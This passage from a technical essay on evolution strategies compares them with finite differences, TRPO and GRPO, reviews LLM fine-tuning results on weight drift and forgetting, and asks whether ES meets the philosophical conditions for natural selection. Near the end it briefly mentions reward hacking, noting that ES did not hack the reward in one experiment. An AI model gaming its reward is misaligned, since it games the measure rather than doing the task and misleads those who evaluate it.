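Lehman and colleagues designed these landscapes to bring out differences, so the results show only that such differences are possible. They also ran a test on a real task, the simulated humanoid. Salimans and colleagues had already seen ES produce sideways and backwards gaits on this task that they never saw from TRPO, which suggested that ES finds different solutions. Lehman and colleagues looked at the parameters instead of the gaits.

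They trained the same network, with about 167,000 weights, separately with ES at σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and the policy-gradient method TRPO. They took ten models from each method, all scoring about 6,000, the usual threshold for a competent walk. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each model and ran each copy 100 times. The robustness score was the median reward of the copies divided by the reward of the original, so 0.5 means the typical copy earned half the original's reward.

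The ES models were more robust than the others under noise of 0.02 (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm had trained with mutations about nine times smaller than this noise, so Lehman and colleagues also tested its models with noise of that smaller size. They were still less robust than the ES models were under the larger noise. Training the genetic algorithm with larger mutations had failed because too few of the mutated networks matched or exceeded their parent's performance.

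In each generation, the genetic algorithm kept the top 5% of 12,501 networks. A network can do well under that rule even if most of its copies fail, as long as a few score highly. ES tries to raise the average score of the parent's copies, which every failed copy lowers. A genetic algorithm can favour robustness indirectly, because more of a robust network's copies survive, but Lehman and colleagues describe this as a second-order effect.

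TRPO's models were more robust than the genetic algorithm's at both noise sizes, even though TRPO is a gradient method that never adds noise to the parameters, while the genetic algorithm has mutation, survival and lineages. So robustness isn't a sign that a method is "evolutionary". Lehman and colleagues left open why TRPO's models were more robust.

The smoothed objective is the natural explanation for the ES models' robustness, because the test applied exactly the noise that ES had trained with, but the comparison doesn't rule out two others. The first is the size of the weights, since noise of 0.02 matters less to a weight of 2 than to a weight of 0.2. The humanoid test used the settings of Salimans and colleagues, who shrink all the weights slightly during training to stop them growing very large compared with the noise, but the robustness score doesn't adjust for differences in weight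 size between methods. The second is random error in the ES updates. With 5,000 mirrored pairs, the formula gives an alignment of 0.17, so each update was mostly sideways movement, and a network that has to keep working despite constant sideways movement may end up robust whatever the objective is.

Running ES on the humanoid with several values of σ would have helped distinguish these explanations. Lehman and colleagues varied σ only on the two-parameter landscapes. They note that the humanoid's reward is so noisy that the differences between offspring might be undetectable with a much smaller σ.

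The benefits of robustness to parameter noise are also unclear. It may make a network easier to compress, because weights that tolerate noise don't need many digits of precision. Lehman and colleagues speculate that such a network might also cope better with a noisy environment or an unfamiliar opponent, but they didn't test this.

### A proof about large networks

Raisbeck and colleagues argued that the distinctions drawn by Lehman and colleagues fade as the number of parameters grows. Their proof compares two formulas. Their version of finite differences moves all the parameters at once in a random direction, divides the change in reward by the distance moved, and multiplies by the direction:

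FD = average of [ (f(θ + σε) − f(θ)) / (σ‖ε‖) ] · ε/‖ε‖

ES = average of [ f(θ + σε) / σ ] · ε

The formulas differ in two ways. Finite differences subtract the parent's reward, which changes nothing on average, and the remaining random error shrinks as the number of offspring grows. Finite differences also divide by ‖ε‖², the squared length of the noise. With many parameters, this length is nearly the same for every offspring, so dividing by it has almost the same effect as changing the learning rate. For the humanoid's 167,000 weights, the squared length typically varies by about 0.35%. With two parameters it varies by 100%, which is why Raisbeck and colleagues regard two-dimensional pictures of ES as misleading.

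The proof is sound, but it covers only finite differences that use the same σ as ES. Lehman and colleagues had compared ES with finite differences that change one parameter at a time by a tiny step. On a many-parameter version of the Donut, with σ large enough for ES to settle in the hole, Raisbeck's finite differences would settle there too, and they would also be maximising the average reward of a cloud of noisy copies. Lehman and colleagues had said they did not want to debate what counts as a finite-difference method, and the proof does not refute their claim about the objective.

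Raisbeck and colleagues concede that the gradient the two methods share "only approximates the policy gradient if σ is small", where "policy gradient" means the true gradient of the parent's own reward. The threshold that Sarkar and colleagues derived for σ falls as parameters are added, so this condition is no easier to meet in larger networks.

Raisbeck and colleagues also conjectured that ES may succeed because it follows the ordinary gradient, and that optimising a whole distribution may have little to do with it. To refute this for a given problem, someone would have to show that training works at a σ where the ES gradient differs from the true one. They thought this unlikely, since finite differences would then have to work equally well with large steps. This objection is weak, because averaging over large steps can give either method a slope to follow where the original reward has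 none. The Gradient Gap is a small example. Training the humanoid worked at σ = 0.02, but nobody had measured how far the ES gradient was from the true one.

Allen and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, later compared the two methods at σ = 0.02 on four simulated walking and hopping tasks, with ten runs each.

| Task | ES, final reward | Finite differences, final reward |
|---|---|---|
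| Ant | 1,657 | 1,717 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,822 | 5,266 |
| Hopper | 1,813 | 3,314 |
| Walker2d | 1,720 | 2,108 |

On three of the tasks, the gap is smaller than the spread between runs. Hopper is an exception, but the two programs weren't perfectly matched. ES used its 40 episodes per update on 20 mirrored pairs, while finite differences tried 40 separate directions. By the alignment formula, 40 directions give an estimate about 1.4 times better aligned than 20 do when there are far more parameters than offspring. The results are roughly what one would expect from the proof. Allen and colleagues didn't measure robustness.

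### Where the trained networks end up

Lange and Sprekeler (2023) made the most direct comparison of the solutions in *Lottery Tickets in Evolutionary Optimization*. They trained small digit-recognising networks by gradient descent and by augmented random search, a close relative of OpenAI's ES. They then blended the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each blend. If accuracy stays high at every proportion, the two networks lie in the same connected region of good solutions.

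They did this as part of a study of pruning, in which they repeatedly trained a network, deleted the smallest 20% of its weights and reset the rest to their starting values. With little pruning, networks from different rounds of gradient descent were connected with almost no loss of accuracy. Networks from different rounds of ES had small dips in accuracy between them. Accuracy fell sharply between a gradient-descent network and an ES network. The ES solutions were also flatter, meaning that the loss rose more slowly when Lange and Sprekeler added random noise to the weights. This difference widened with pruning because the gradient-descent solutions became sharper much faster.

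In small networks, the two methods find different solutions, and the ES solutions are more tolerant of noise, as Lehman and colleagues would predict. The cause is less clear. Lange and Sprekeler found that weight sizes explain part of the separation, because gradient descent produced larger weights. Random error could explain more of it, since it moves an ES run far in directions other than the gradient's, and two networks can have very different weights but behave the same way. Lange and Sprekeler didn't include the right control for this, which would be Zhang's proxy, SGD with matching noise. If that landed as far from plain SGD as ES does, the smoothed objective wouldn't be needed to explain the distance.

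Theory gives a reason to expect flatter solutions even at small σ. Large networks usually have many equally good parameter settings. The ordinary gradient is zero among these, so the only consistent influence left is the small extra term in the smoothed objective, which favours gentle curvature. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) proves a result of this kind for methods that, like ES, estimate a gradient by scoring two randomly perturbed points. On smooth convex functions, these methods approach the flattest minimum, defined as the one with the lowest trace of the second-derivative matrix. Experiments with simple classifiers and a small language model supported the theory. However, the number of steps in the guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, which is about 10¹⁹ for 60,000 parameters, and the loss of a neural network isn't convex. A small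 σ may therefore weaken the preference for flat solutions without removing it.

The size of the noise can matter more than whether a method averages its offspring or selects among them. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure very close to the Berlin group's two rules from 1964. The procedure mutates every weight of a single network at random and keeps the result if the loss is no higher. The paper proves that, in the limit of small mutations, this is gradient descent plus random noise. Very near the parent, the loss is almost a straight slope, so about half of all mutations lead downhill, and the procedure keeps only those. The network moves downhill by an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per attempt, however steep the slope is. Simulations with mutations of ordinary size agreed with the proof for both shallow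 and deep networks.

With larger noise, averaging over the offspring can improve the parent even when selecting one of them to replace it would not. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a digit-recognising network with 60,000 parameters using only 16 offspring per update and σ = 0.04. For nearly all of training, the offspring scored worse than their parent, but the parent kept improving.

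Their explanation relies on the offspring forming a shell around the parent, all at about the same distance from it. Once a network is fairly good, the reward curves downwards in most directions, so a long random step loses reward. Because the offspring are about equally far away, they lose roughly the same amount, and subtracting the average reward cancels this shared loss. The remaining differences still reflect the slope. Averaging the offspring then produces a much shorter step. With these settings, the parent moves about 1.2 units per update, while each offspring is about 9.8 units away, eight times as far. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the parent loses about 1/64 as much as an offspring. Along the gradient, the parent can move by up to 0.02 on average, half the typical movement of a single offspring in that direction.

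Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm, distinct from gradient descent. In their derivation, though, the average update points along the ordinary gradient, and everything at right angles to it is random error. The offspring's low scores don't contradict this, because the smoothed objective can be far below the parent's reward and still have the same slope. The experiment does rule out the explanation that ES works by finding better offspring. At the same σ, the 1964 rule of keeping a mutation only if it is no worse would have rejected almost every mutation and nearly stopped training.

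## What happens when evolution strategies train large language models?

ES trained the digit-recognising networks from random weights. A large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and ES only fine-tunes it, which means adjusting the trained model to do better at a particular task. The model also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the largest of those networks, yet 30 offspring per update are enough.

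### Thirty offspring

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and GRPO, the two standard reinforcement-learning methods for language models, both of which are policy-gradient methods.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) usually uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. It makes responses more likely when they earn more reward than predicted. PPO also limits how much an update can improve the training objective by changing the probability of any one token (a word or piece of a word).

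GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps this limit but drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, including tokens that didn't affect the outcome.

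This is the same z-score that Qiu and colleagues apply to the offspring in ES. But GRPO compares several responses from one model, while ES compares 30 slightly different models. Each of those models always picks its most likely next token (greedy decoding), so all the randomness is in the weights.

The table gives the percentage of Countdown puzzles solved. The reinforcement-learning column shows the best of five runs using PPO, GRPO and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO.

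| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models with one set of hyperparameters (N = 30, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005), even though the team tuned the reinforcement-learning runs separately for each model. The ES runs also used no mirrored pairs, ranking or other refinements.

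The size of the lead is less certain, because GRPO's results depend heavily on the implementation. On the smallest Qwen model, one version of GRPO reached 0.5% and another 13%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks. On Countdown with the 1B Llama model, their ES score of 15.2% was close to the 16.8% in the table, but their GRPO run reached 37.6%. On standard mathematics benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues themselves describe ES only as competitive with reinforcement learning. ES and GRPO are probably about equally good at this kind of task, and which one scores higher depends a lot on how GRPO was set up.

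Even a draw was surprising, because the alignment formula predicts that an estimate from 30 offspring will be almost exactly at right angles to the gradient. For a model with 4 billion parameters, matching the 3.9% correlation that Zhang and colleagues measured would take about six million noise directions per update.

### A hundred times further for the same accuracy

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, looked at what happens to the weights. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks, using 200 training questions for each. They switched off GRPO's optional penalty for drifting away from the original model, so neither method had anything holding it in place. These are the accuracies, in percent, when the model learned one task alone:

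| Task | Before | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

They then trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 ES updates for each. After Countdown, the distance from the original weights (the square root of the summed squared changes) was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. ES had changed nearly every weight, while about 88% of the weights in the GRPO model had changed by less than 0.00001.

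Hoy and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the ES update into a signal and a random walk. In directions that affect the reward, ES makes progress much as gradient descent does. In directions that don't, no reward differences pull the parent either way, but averaging 30 noise vectors doesn't make them cancel completely. What is left over after each update is a random step of typical size α/√N in every weight. After T updates these steps add up to α√(T/N) per weight, and over d weights the total distance is

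√(α²Td/N).

Their settings were α = 0.00075 and N = 30. With 100 updates and 4 billion parameters, the formula gives 86.6. It does just as well for the later tasks:

| Updates so far | Predicted distance | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Four billion is a rounded figure, so some of this precision is luck. When Hoy and colleagues fitted the formula to whole training runs of this model and a Llama model, it was accurate to within 4%.

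Part of the match follows from the normalisation. Dailey and colleagues show that z-scoring the rewards fixes the length of an ES step almost completely, so a run with meaningless rewards would take steps of about the same length. The table also shows that the distance grows with the square root of the number of updates. It would have grown faster if the steps had pointed in the same direction to any large extent.

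The same algebra shows that the average ES update, for a given parent, is at most α long, so the consistent part of the movement adds up to at most 0.075 units over 100 updates. The other 87 or so units are random. Random steps are as likely to go down a slope as up it, so the consistent 0.075 units must account for most of what ES learned. GRPO moved 13 times that distance to reach a similar accuracy, which suggests that much of its movement is unnecessary too.

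The ES and GRPO updates are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. A gradient estimate from 30 offspring would also be almost at right angles to the GRPO update, so the low cosine isn't evidence that ES is doing something other than following a gradient. The signal has a length of at most 0.075 within a total movement of length 87, which limits the cosine with any direction fixed in advance to about 0.0009. For comparison, a purely random direction in 4 billion dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.000016 with the GRPO update.

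Hoy and colleagues also blended the ES and GRPO weights in three proportions and found no loss barrier (a region of bad performance between the two solutions). Some blends did better than either model. Lange and Sprekeler, by contrast, found that accuracy fell sharply between ES and gradient-descent solutions in small networks. Hoy and colleagues fine-tuned both of their models from the same pretrained model, and a barrier would be surprising if most of the distance between the two is random movement in directions that don't matter for the task.

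Moving the original model gradually along the GRPO update raised task accuracy quickly, but accuracy fell again soon after the trained model's position. Moving it along the ES update raised accuracy slowly over a far greater distance. The ES update also lowered performance on tests unrelated to training about as much as moving in a random direction did.

Models with similar accuracy can still behave differently. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 32 answers per question and counted how often at least one was correct. After training on easy mathematics problems, GRPO models did worse than the original model with both 16 and 32 samples in 15 of 18 comparisons, because GRPO had concentrated probability on fewer kinds of answer. ES models did better than the original on average. Hayes and colleagues found a similar pattern.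 However, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more than ES did in Ba's experiments, so the ES models may have kept more variety partly because training had changed their answers less.

### Does the random walk cause forgetting?

A model that changes all its weights at random might lose abilities that the training task doesn't test, which is called catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and checked its performance throughout on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag score kept falling as training continued and ended about 10% below its peak. GRPO's HellaSwag score stayed stable. After 500 updates, the ES weights had moved about a thousand times as far as the GRPO weights, and Abdi and colleagues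 attribute the forgetting to these large, dense changes.

Hoy and colleagues found a milder loss. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With ES, performance fell more on tasks from earlier in the training. A Llama model's Countdown accuracy dropped from 37.4% just after training on that task to 20.3% after three more tasks, while with GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

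Ba and colleagues dispute the cause of the earlier forgetting. They think the model overfit, meaning it adapted too closely to a small set of training examples. Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 examples and a single test of forgetting. In Ba and colleagues' experiments, the model largely kept its other abilities under suitable settings. They also found that ES's gains came from the small share of weights that changed most, and that most of the movement in the weights had little effect on what the model did.

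Running ES with the rewards shuffled among the offspring would help separate drift from overfitting, because the weights would drift just as far but the model would have nothing to learn. In the closest evidence so far, Hoy and colleagues found that moving the weights in random directions damages unrelated abilities about as much as the ES update does, which supports drift as at least part of the cause.

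A small drift may be harmless, which could explain why the results differ. At Hoy's settings, 100 updates change each weight by about 0.0014, slightly less than the noise of 0.0015 that ES adds to make an offspring. The trained model is about as far from the original as an offspring is from its parent, and most offspring still work. At the settings of Qiu and colleagues, 500 updates move the model about twice as far as the noise moves an offspring. Stopping earlier would reduce the drift. A larger population would too, but halving the drift this way takes four times as many offspring.

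### Why the landscape allows small populations

Thirty offspring can be enough only if fine-tuning depends on far fewer directions than the model has parameters. This idea is older than the ES results. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) restricted fine-tuning to a small number of adjustable quantities, each moving many weights together, and found that this could work as well as adjusting every weight. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this might explain why their small populations were enough.

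The formula for a round hill, N/(N + d + 1), shows how much it could help if only a few directions affect the reward. If the reward depends on only 100 directions, d becomes 100 regardless of the total number of parameters, and 30 offspring remove about 23% of the squared distance to the top per update. With 1,000 directions, they remove about 3%.

Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that real models are like this, with a reward that curves strongly in a few "stiff" directions and hardly at all in the rest. They also argue that the number of stiff directions doesn't grow in proportion to model size. They made 240 noisy copies of each of four Qwen models, from 0.5B to 7B parameters, and calculated how much the best of N copies would typically improve on the original. On three tasks, the improvement levelled off at around 30 to 40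 copies for every model size. This evidence is indirect, since they didn't measure the curvature itself.

The levelling-off is weak evidence, because the best of N random draws nearly always levels off as N grows. For draws from a bell curve, increasing N from 30 to 50 raises the expected best only from 2.04 to 2.25 standard deviations above the average. Stronger evidence is that larger models didn't need more copies, and that the best copy still improved on the original at every size. If only one rare direction led to improvement, adding parameters should have made that direction harder to find.

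Liang and colleagues use the same picture to explain why the training reward often rises, peaks and then declines, as they saw with both ES and GRPO when training on 100 mathematics problems. In their simplified model, progress in the stiff directions is fast but soon ends, while random movement in the weakly curved directions continues until it starts to lower the reward. Z-scores make this worse for ES because they keep the steps the same length even when there is nothing left to learn.

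Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dropped the updates. They added noise to pretrained models at σ = 0.001 and counted how often a random change improved the score on a task. The share of changes that helped rose steadily with model size. A change that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

RandOpt makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, keeps the best 50 or so, and lets them vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, it mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES on models of up to 8 billion parameters. However, voting takes about 50 times as much computation per answer, and some of the gains came from better formatting instead of better reasoning. It is hard to call RandOpt gradient estimation, since it only tries random changes, selects the best models and combines their answers.

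In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue simple curves. Without pretraining, random changes to the weights barely altered its predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different random changes produced different plausible continuations. Some of these fitted the target well, so pretraining had brought the weights close to useful variants. This is consistent with the finding by Sarkar and colleagues that ES needs large populations to train a language model from scratch.

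### Better parents from worse offspring

If good models are common near a pretrained one, ES might work by finding them and moving towards them. Dailey and colleagues tested this by tracking how many offspring scored higher than their parent. They trained a 7B Qwen model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 updates, scoring every offspring on all 800 training problems.

At the start of training, many offspring beat the parent, as Gan and Isola would predict. Partway through, the number fell to zero, but the parent kept improving. By the last update on Sudoku, the average offspring scored several standard deviations below its parent. Dailey and colleagues attribute this to a loss from curvature that all the offspring share, the same explanation they give for the digit-recognising network.

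The explanation works only if an offspring's rank still carries information when every offspring is bad. Dailey and colleagues tested this by scoring the model at different distances along each of 300 random directions. Directions that did relatively well at a large distance also tended to do relatively well at a small one, although the correlation weakened as the gap between the two distances grew.

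They also tried following only the best of the 30 offspring, shrinking its noise vector to the length of a normal ES update. Training still made progress, but less than with averaging. This is expected because the best of 30 draws from a bell curve is about 2.04 standard deviations above the average, and shrinking the vector divides this by √30, or about 5.5. Following the best offspring therefore moves the model only about 37% as far along the gradient as a weighted-average step of the same length.

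Averaging over the offspring still leaves a lot of noise in each update. When differences in reward come entirely from the slope, an update moves the parent by α along the gradient and by about α√(d/N) at right angles to it. With d = 7 billion parameters and N = 30 offspring, the sideways movement is about 15,000 times as long as the movement along the gradient. It does little harm at each step because the reward is nearly flat in most of those directions.

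Dailey and colleagues also tried smaller noise, with σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025. More offspring beat their parent, but training made much less progress than with σ = 0.001, because the reward is jagged at small scales. A tiny change in the weights flips a few answers between right and wrong, more or less by chance, and these flips hide the reward's slope. They affect comparisons between offspring as measurement error would, even though greedy decoding makes the scores repeatable.

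Their formula for the useful part of the update shows the trade-off:

signal = α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + s²/σ² + σ² tr(Q²)/2)

Here g is the slope, s is the size of the chance variation in the scores, and Q describes how the reward curves downwards. The first term under the root is the slope's contribution to the differences between offspring, and the other two are interference. Doubling σ divides the chance term by four, because moving further along the slope changes the score more. It also multiplies the curvature term by four, because offspring differ more in how strongly the reward bends along their directions. The signal is strongest where these two terms are equal, at σ⁴ = 2s²/tr(Q²).

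At that σ, we should expect bad offspring. If the slope adds little to the differences between offspring, and if r directions curve equally, then by the formulas the average offspring is √r/2 standard deviations below its parent. The best of 30 is typically about two standard deviations above the average, so even the best tends to be worse than the parent once r exceeds about 17. A few dozen curved directions would therefore be enough to make even the best offspring tend to be worse than its parent, which is compatible with the low-dimensional landscape that Liang and colleagues propose.

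The formula for the signal doesn't contain the population size, N. Adding offspring only shortens the sideways movement, which lowers reward through curvature by an amount proportional to 1/N. Once that loss is small, more offspring bring almost no benefit. In the Sudoku runs, the gain per update levelled off at a population of about 30.

### Which gradient, and how new is the method?

Dailey and colleagues call their result a "paradigm shift", and Qiu and colleagues call ES "fundamentally different" from reinforcement learning, partly because it did not hack the reward in an experiment on short answers. ES does differ from GRPO in what it perturbs, how far the weights move and which answers the model retains. But the explanation Dailey and colleagues give still describes gradient estimation. They treat the average update as pointing along the slope and everything else as noise, which averaging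 reduces. A larger batch also reduces noise in SGD, with similar diminishing returns. Their introduction calls accurate gradient estimation infeasible with such small populations. That is true of any single update, but learning only requires the updates to point the right way on average.

ES follows the gradient of the smoothed reward, not that of the parent's own reward, which is zero almost everywhere when decoding is greedy and answers are marked right or wrong. Training therefore works at a σ where the two gradients differ, which is the kind of counterexample Raisbeck and colleagues thought unlikely. Finite differences with equally large steps would presumably work too, but only by climbing the same smoothed reward.

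The evidence is less favorable to the idea that ES succeeds by finding offspring better than the parent. That may happen at the start of fine-tuning, and RandOpt shows that such a search can work on its own, but it can't explain the later updates, when there were no better offspring to find. Still, taking a short step toward the best of 30 offspring improved the parent even when all 30 were worse than it, so selection among offspring can also follow a gradient.

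Some methods called ES do not estimate a gradient, even on average. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses the low-rank version of ES that Sarkar and colleagues built for large models and finds that its average update is a filtered version of the gradient. The filtered update may not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no single quantity that the method is maximizing. The update can also move the parent away from a local optimum.

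## Does an evolution strategy meet the conditions for natural selection?

An algorithm that follows a gradient could also be a form of natural selection. Biologists and philosophers have developed conditions for natural selection that don't depend on any particular kind of organism, so we can check whether the ES update meets them.

### Lewontin's conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote what is probably the most cited version. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

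- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differences in reproduction: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and their offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three hold, the population evolves.

The principles don't require genes, because any mechanism of inheritance will do. They don't require a struggle over scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one strain divides faster.

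The individuals don't have to be alive. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA molecules in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors sometimes produced a molecule that multiplied faster, and its descendants came to outnumber the others. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number, while a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. At those rates, after 41 minutes one original molecule would have about 1,000 descendants and one mutant would have about 1.5 million.

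The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that the third principle is faulty because a trait has to be heritable but fitness itself doesn't. If tall individuals have more offspring this year and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height never affects reproduction again. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.

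Godfrey-Smith also rejects the requirements that new variation be random and that selection be natural rather than artificial, either of which might have ruled out software. A program that picks networks by their score can therefore meet the conditions, although where the score comes from will matter for the question of drives.

Copying by computer doesn't rule out reproduction either. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a 2011 exchange of reviews and replies about Godfrey-Smith's work, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues discuss an imaginary couple who have their genomes sequenced. A program mixes the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. Godfrey-Smith accepts that the baby is the couple's offspring. He compares the case to retroviruses such as HIV, which get an infected cell to build new virus particles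 without passing on any of their own material.

### Clear and marginal cases

A population either meets Lewontin's conditions or doesn't, but Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A Darwinian population is one that can change by natural selection. In clear cases, which Godfrey-Smith calls paradigm cases, the population can evolve new and useful structures such as eyes. In marginal cases, some of the ingredients of natural selection are missing or only weakly present.

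In a review titled *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, O'Connor (2012) lists five of the properties that separate clear cases from marginal ones:

- how faithfully offspring inherit traits
- how much variation there is
- how far individuals compete to reproduce
- how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning that small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness
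- how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of, say, where lightning strikes

A low value on even one of these can spoil the process. If copying is too inaccurate, for example, useful changes disappear faster than they build up.

ES would score fairly high on some of these scales, since a run with 10,000 offspring has plenty of variation and an offspring's reward depends largely on its own parameters. Smoothness is harder to score. O'Connor points out that a landscape that is half flat and half rugged could have the same average smoothness as one that is moderately smooth everywhere, yet populations would evolve differently on the two. The reward landscape of a large language model seems to be nearly flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few, so a single smoothness score would not describe it well either.

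But these scales often can't be applied until we know which things are the individuals and which of them reproduce. For reproduction, Godfrey-Smith starts from three criteria. There must be a new individual, specific existing individuals must be its main cause, and it must be of the same kind as they are. He interprets these generously, so a strawberry plant that grows from another plant's runner can count, even though it is genetically almost identical to that plant and may still be attached to it. But he does insist that we know "who came from who".

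### Where the ES update fails

ES has variation. Each offspring has its own noise, and the differences in noise lead to differences in reward. However, the program draws new noise for every update, from a bell curve of the same width. None of the differences among one generation's offspring carry over as differences among the next generation's.

An evolution strategy has no differences in reproduction. Its parent has no rivals that could produce more or fewer offspring. The offspring do have rivals, but the program deletes all of them, including the best, before any can reproduce. This is why Zhang and colleagues call them "pseudo-offspring". Lewontin ruled out natural selection among the earliest organic molecules for a similar reason. They formed by chemical reactions among their ingredients, and none served as a template for more.

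If we instead count the next parent as the joint child of all the offspring, the offspring still don't differ in how many children they have. Each has exactly one child, the same one, and they differ only in how strongly they influence it. Zhang and colleagues compare the ES update to hundreds or thousands of individuals mating all at once, which they note doesn't happen in nature.

Even simple culling would be closer to natural selection than ES is. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which a disease kills more individuals of one type than of another and nobody reproduces. The population's make-up changes, but he largely agrees with the view that this is only part of natural selection. ES lacks even selective culling, because the death of offspring doesn't depend on their reward.

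The heredity condition also fails, though less obviously, since every offspring closely resembles its parent. Lewontin requires a correlation between parents and offspring, so that tall parents, for example, tend to have taller children than short parents do. Such a correlation can only exist among several parents that differ from each other, and here each generation has only one.

The next parent also inherits very little from any one offspring. Qiu and colleagues fold σ into the learning rate in their language-model runs, so an offspring that scores one standard deviation above average contributes α/(Nσ) of its difference from the old parent. With α = 0.0005, N = 30 and σ = 0.001, that fraction is 1/60, or −1/60 for an offspring one standard deviation below average.

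### Bad offspring push

The minus sign has no counterpart in reproduction, because an organism can't have fewer than zero offspring. The simplest mathematical model of natural selection, the replicator dynamics, makes this clear. Godfrey-Smith gives it in a later textbook chapter, *Evolution and Natural Selection*. If a share p of the population is of type A, and types A and B have on average W_A and W_B offspring, the share of type A in the next generation is

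p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B).

If half the population is type A, with three offspring each, and the other half is type B, with one each, type A's share rises to three quarters. At worst, a type has no offspring and disappears, and its failure to reproduce can't make the population any less like it than that.

In ES with normalised rewards, an offspring that scores badly can push the parent away from itself. With ranks, the worst offspring pushes the parent away exactly as strongly as the best one pulls it closer. With z-scores, the positive and negative weights sum to the same magnitude, although one outstanding offspring can have more weight than any single bad one.

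The one-parameter example, with reward −(x − 3)², shows the difference. Suppose the parent is at x = 4, σ is 0.5, and the two draws happen to be +1 and +2. The offspring are then at 4.5 and 5, with rewards of −2.25 and −4, and their z-scores are +1 and −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parent moves by

0.1 × (1 − 2) / (2 × 0.5) = −0.1,

which takes it to 3.9. Both offspring were to the right of the parent and worse than it, yet it moved left and improved. If the two offspring had reproduced by making exact copies of themselves, the average of their children would have been somewhere between 4.5 and 5. Even if the parent had competed with them, the average couldn't have been lower than 4.

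This is how an ES parent can keep improving even when all its offspring are worse than the parent. In the replicator dynamics, mutants that are all worse than the existing type would die out.

### Nothing to compete across generations

Philosophers disagree about how important competition is to natural selection. Lewontin thought selection could occur without it, as in his example of bacteria with unlimited broth. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) develops a suggestion of Godfrey-Smith's and argues that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the clear cases of natural selection.

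Offspring in ES compete in a limited way. Because the program normalises the rewards within each batch, a higher reward for one offspring lowers the weights of others. But that competition ends with the update. In the RNA experiments, the resistant mutant won because its advantage multiplied at every doubling. An ES offspring leaves no line of descendants, so no advantage can multiply this way and no line can replace another.

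### The best case for the name

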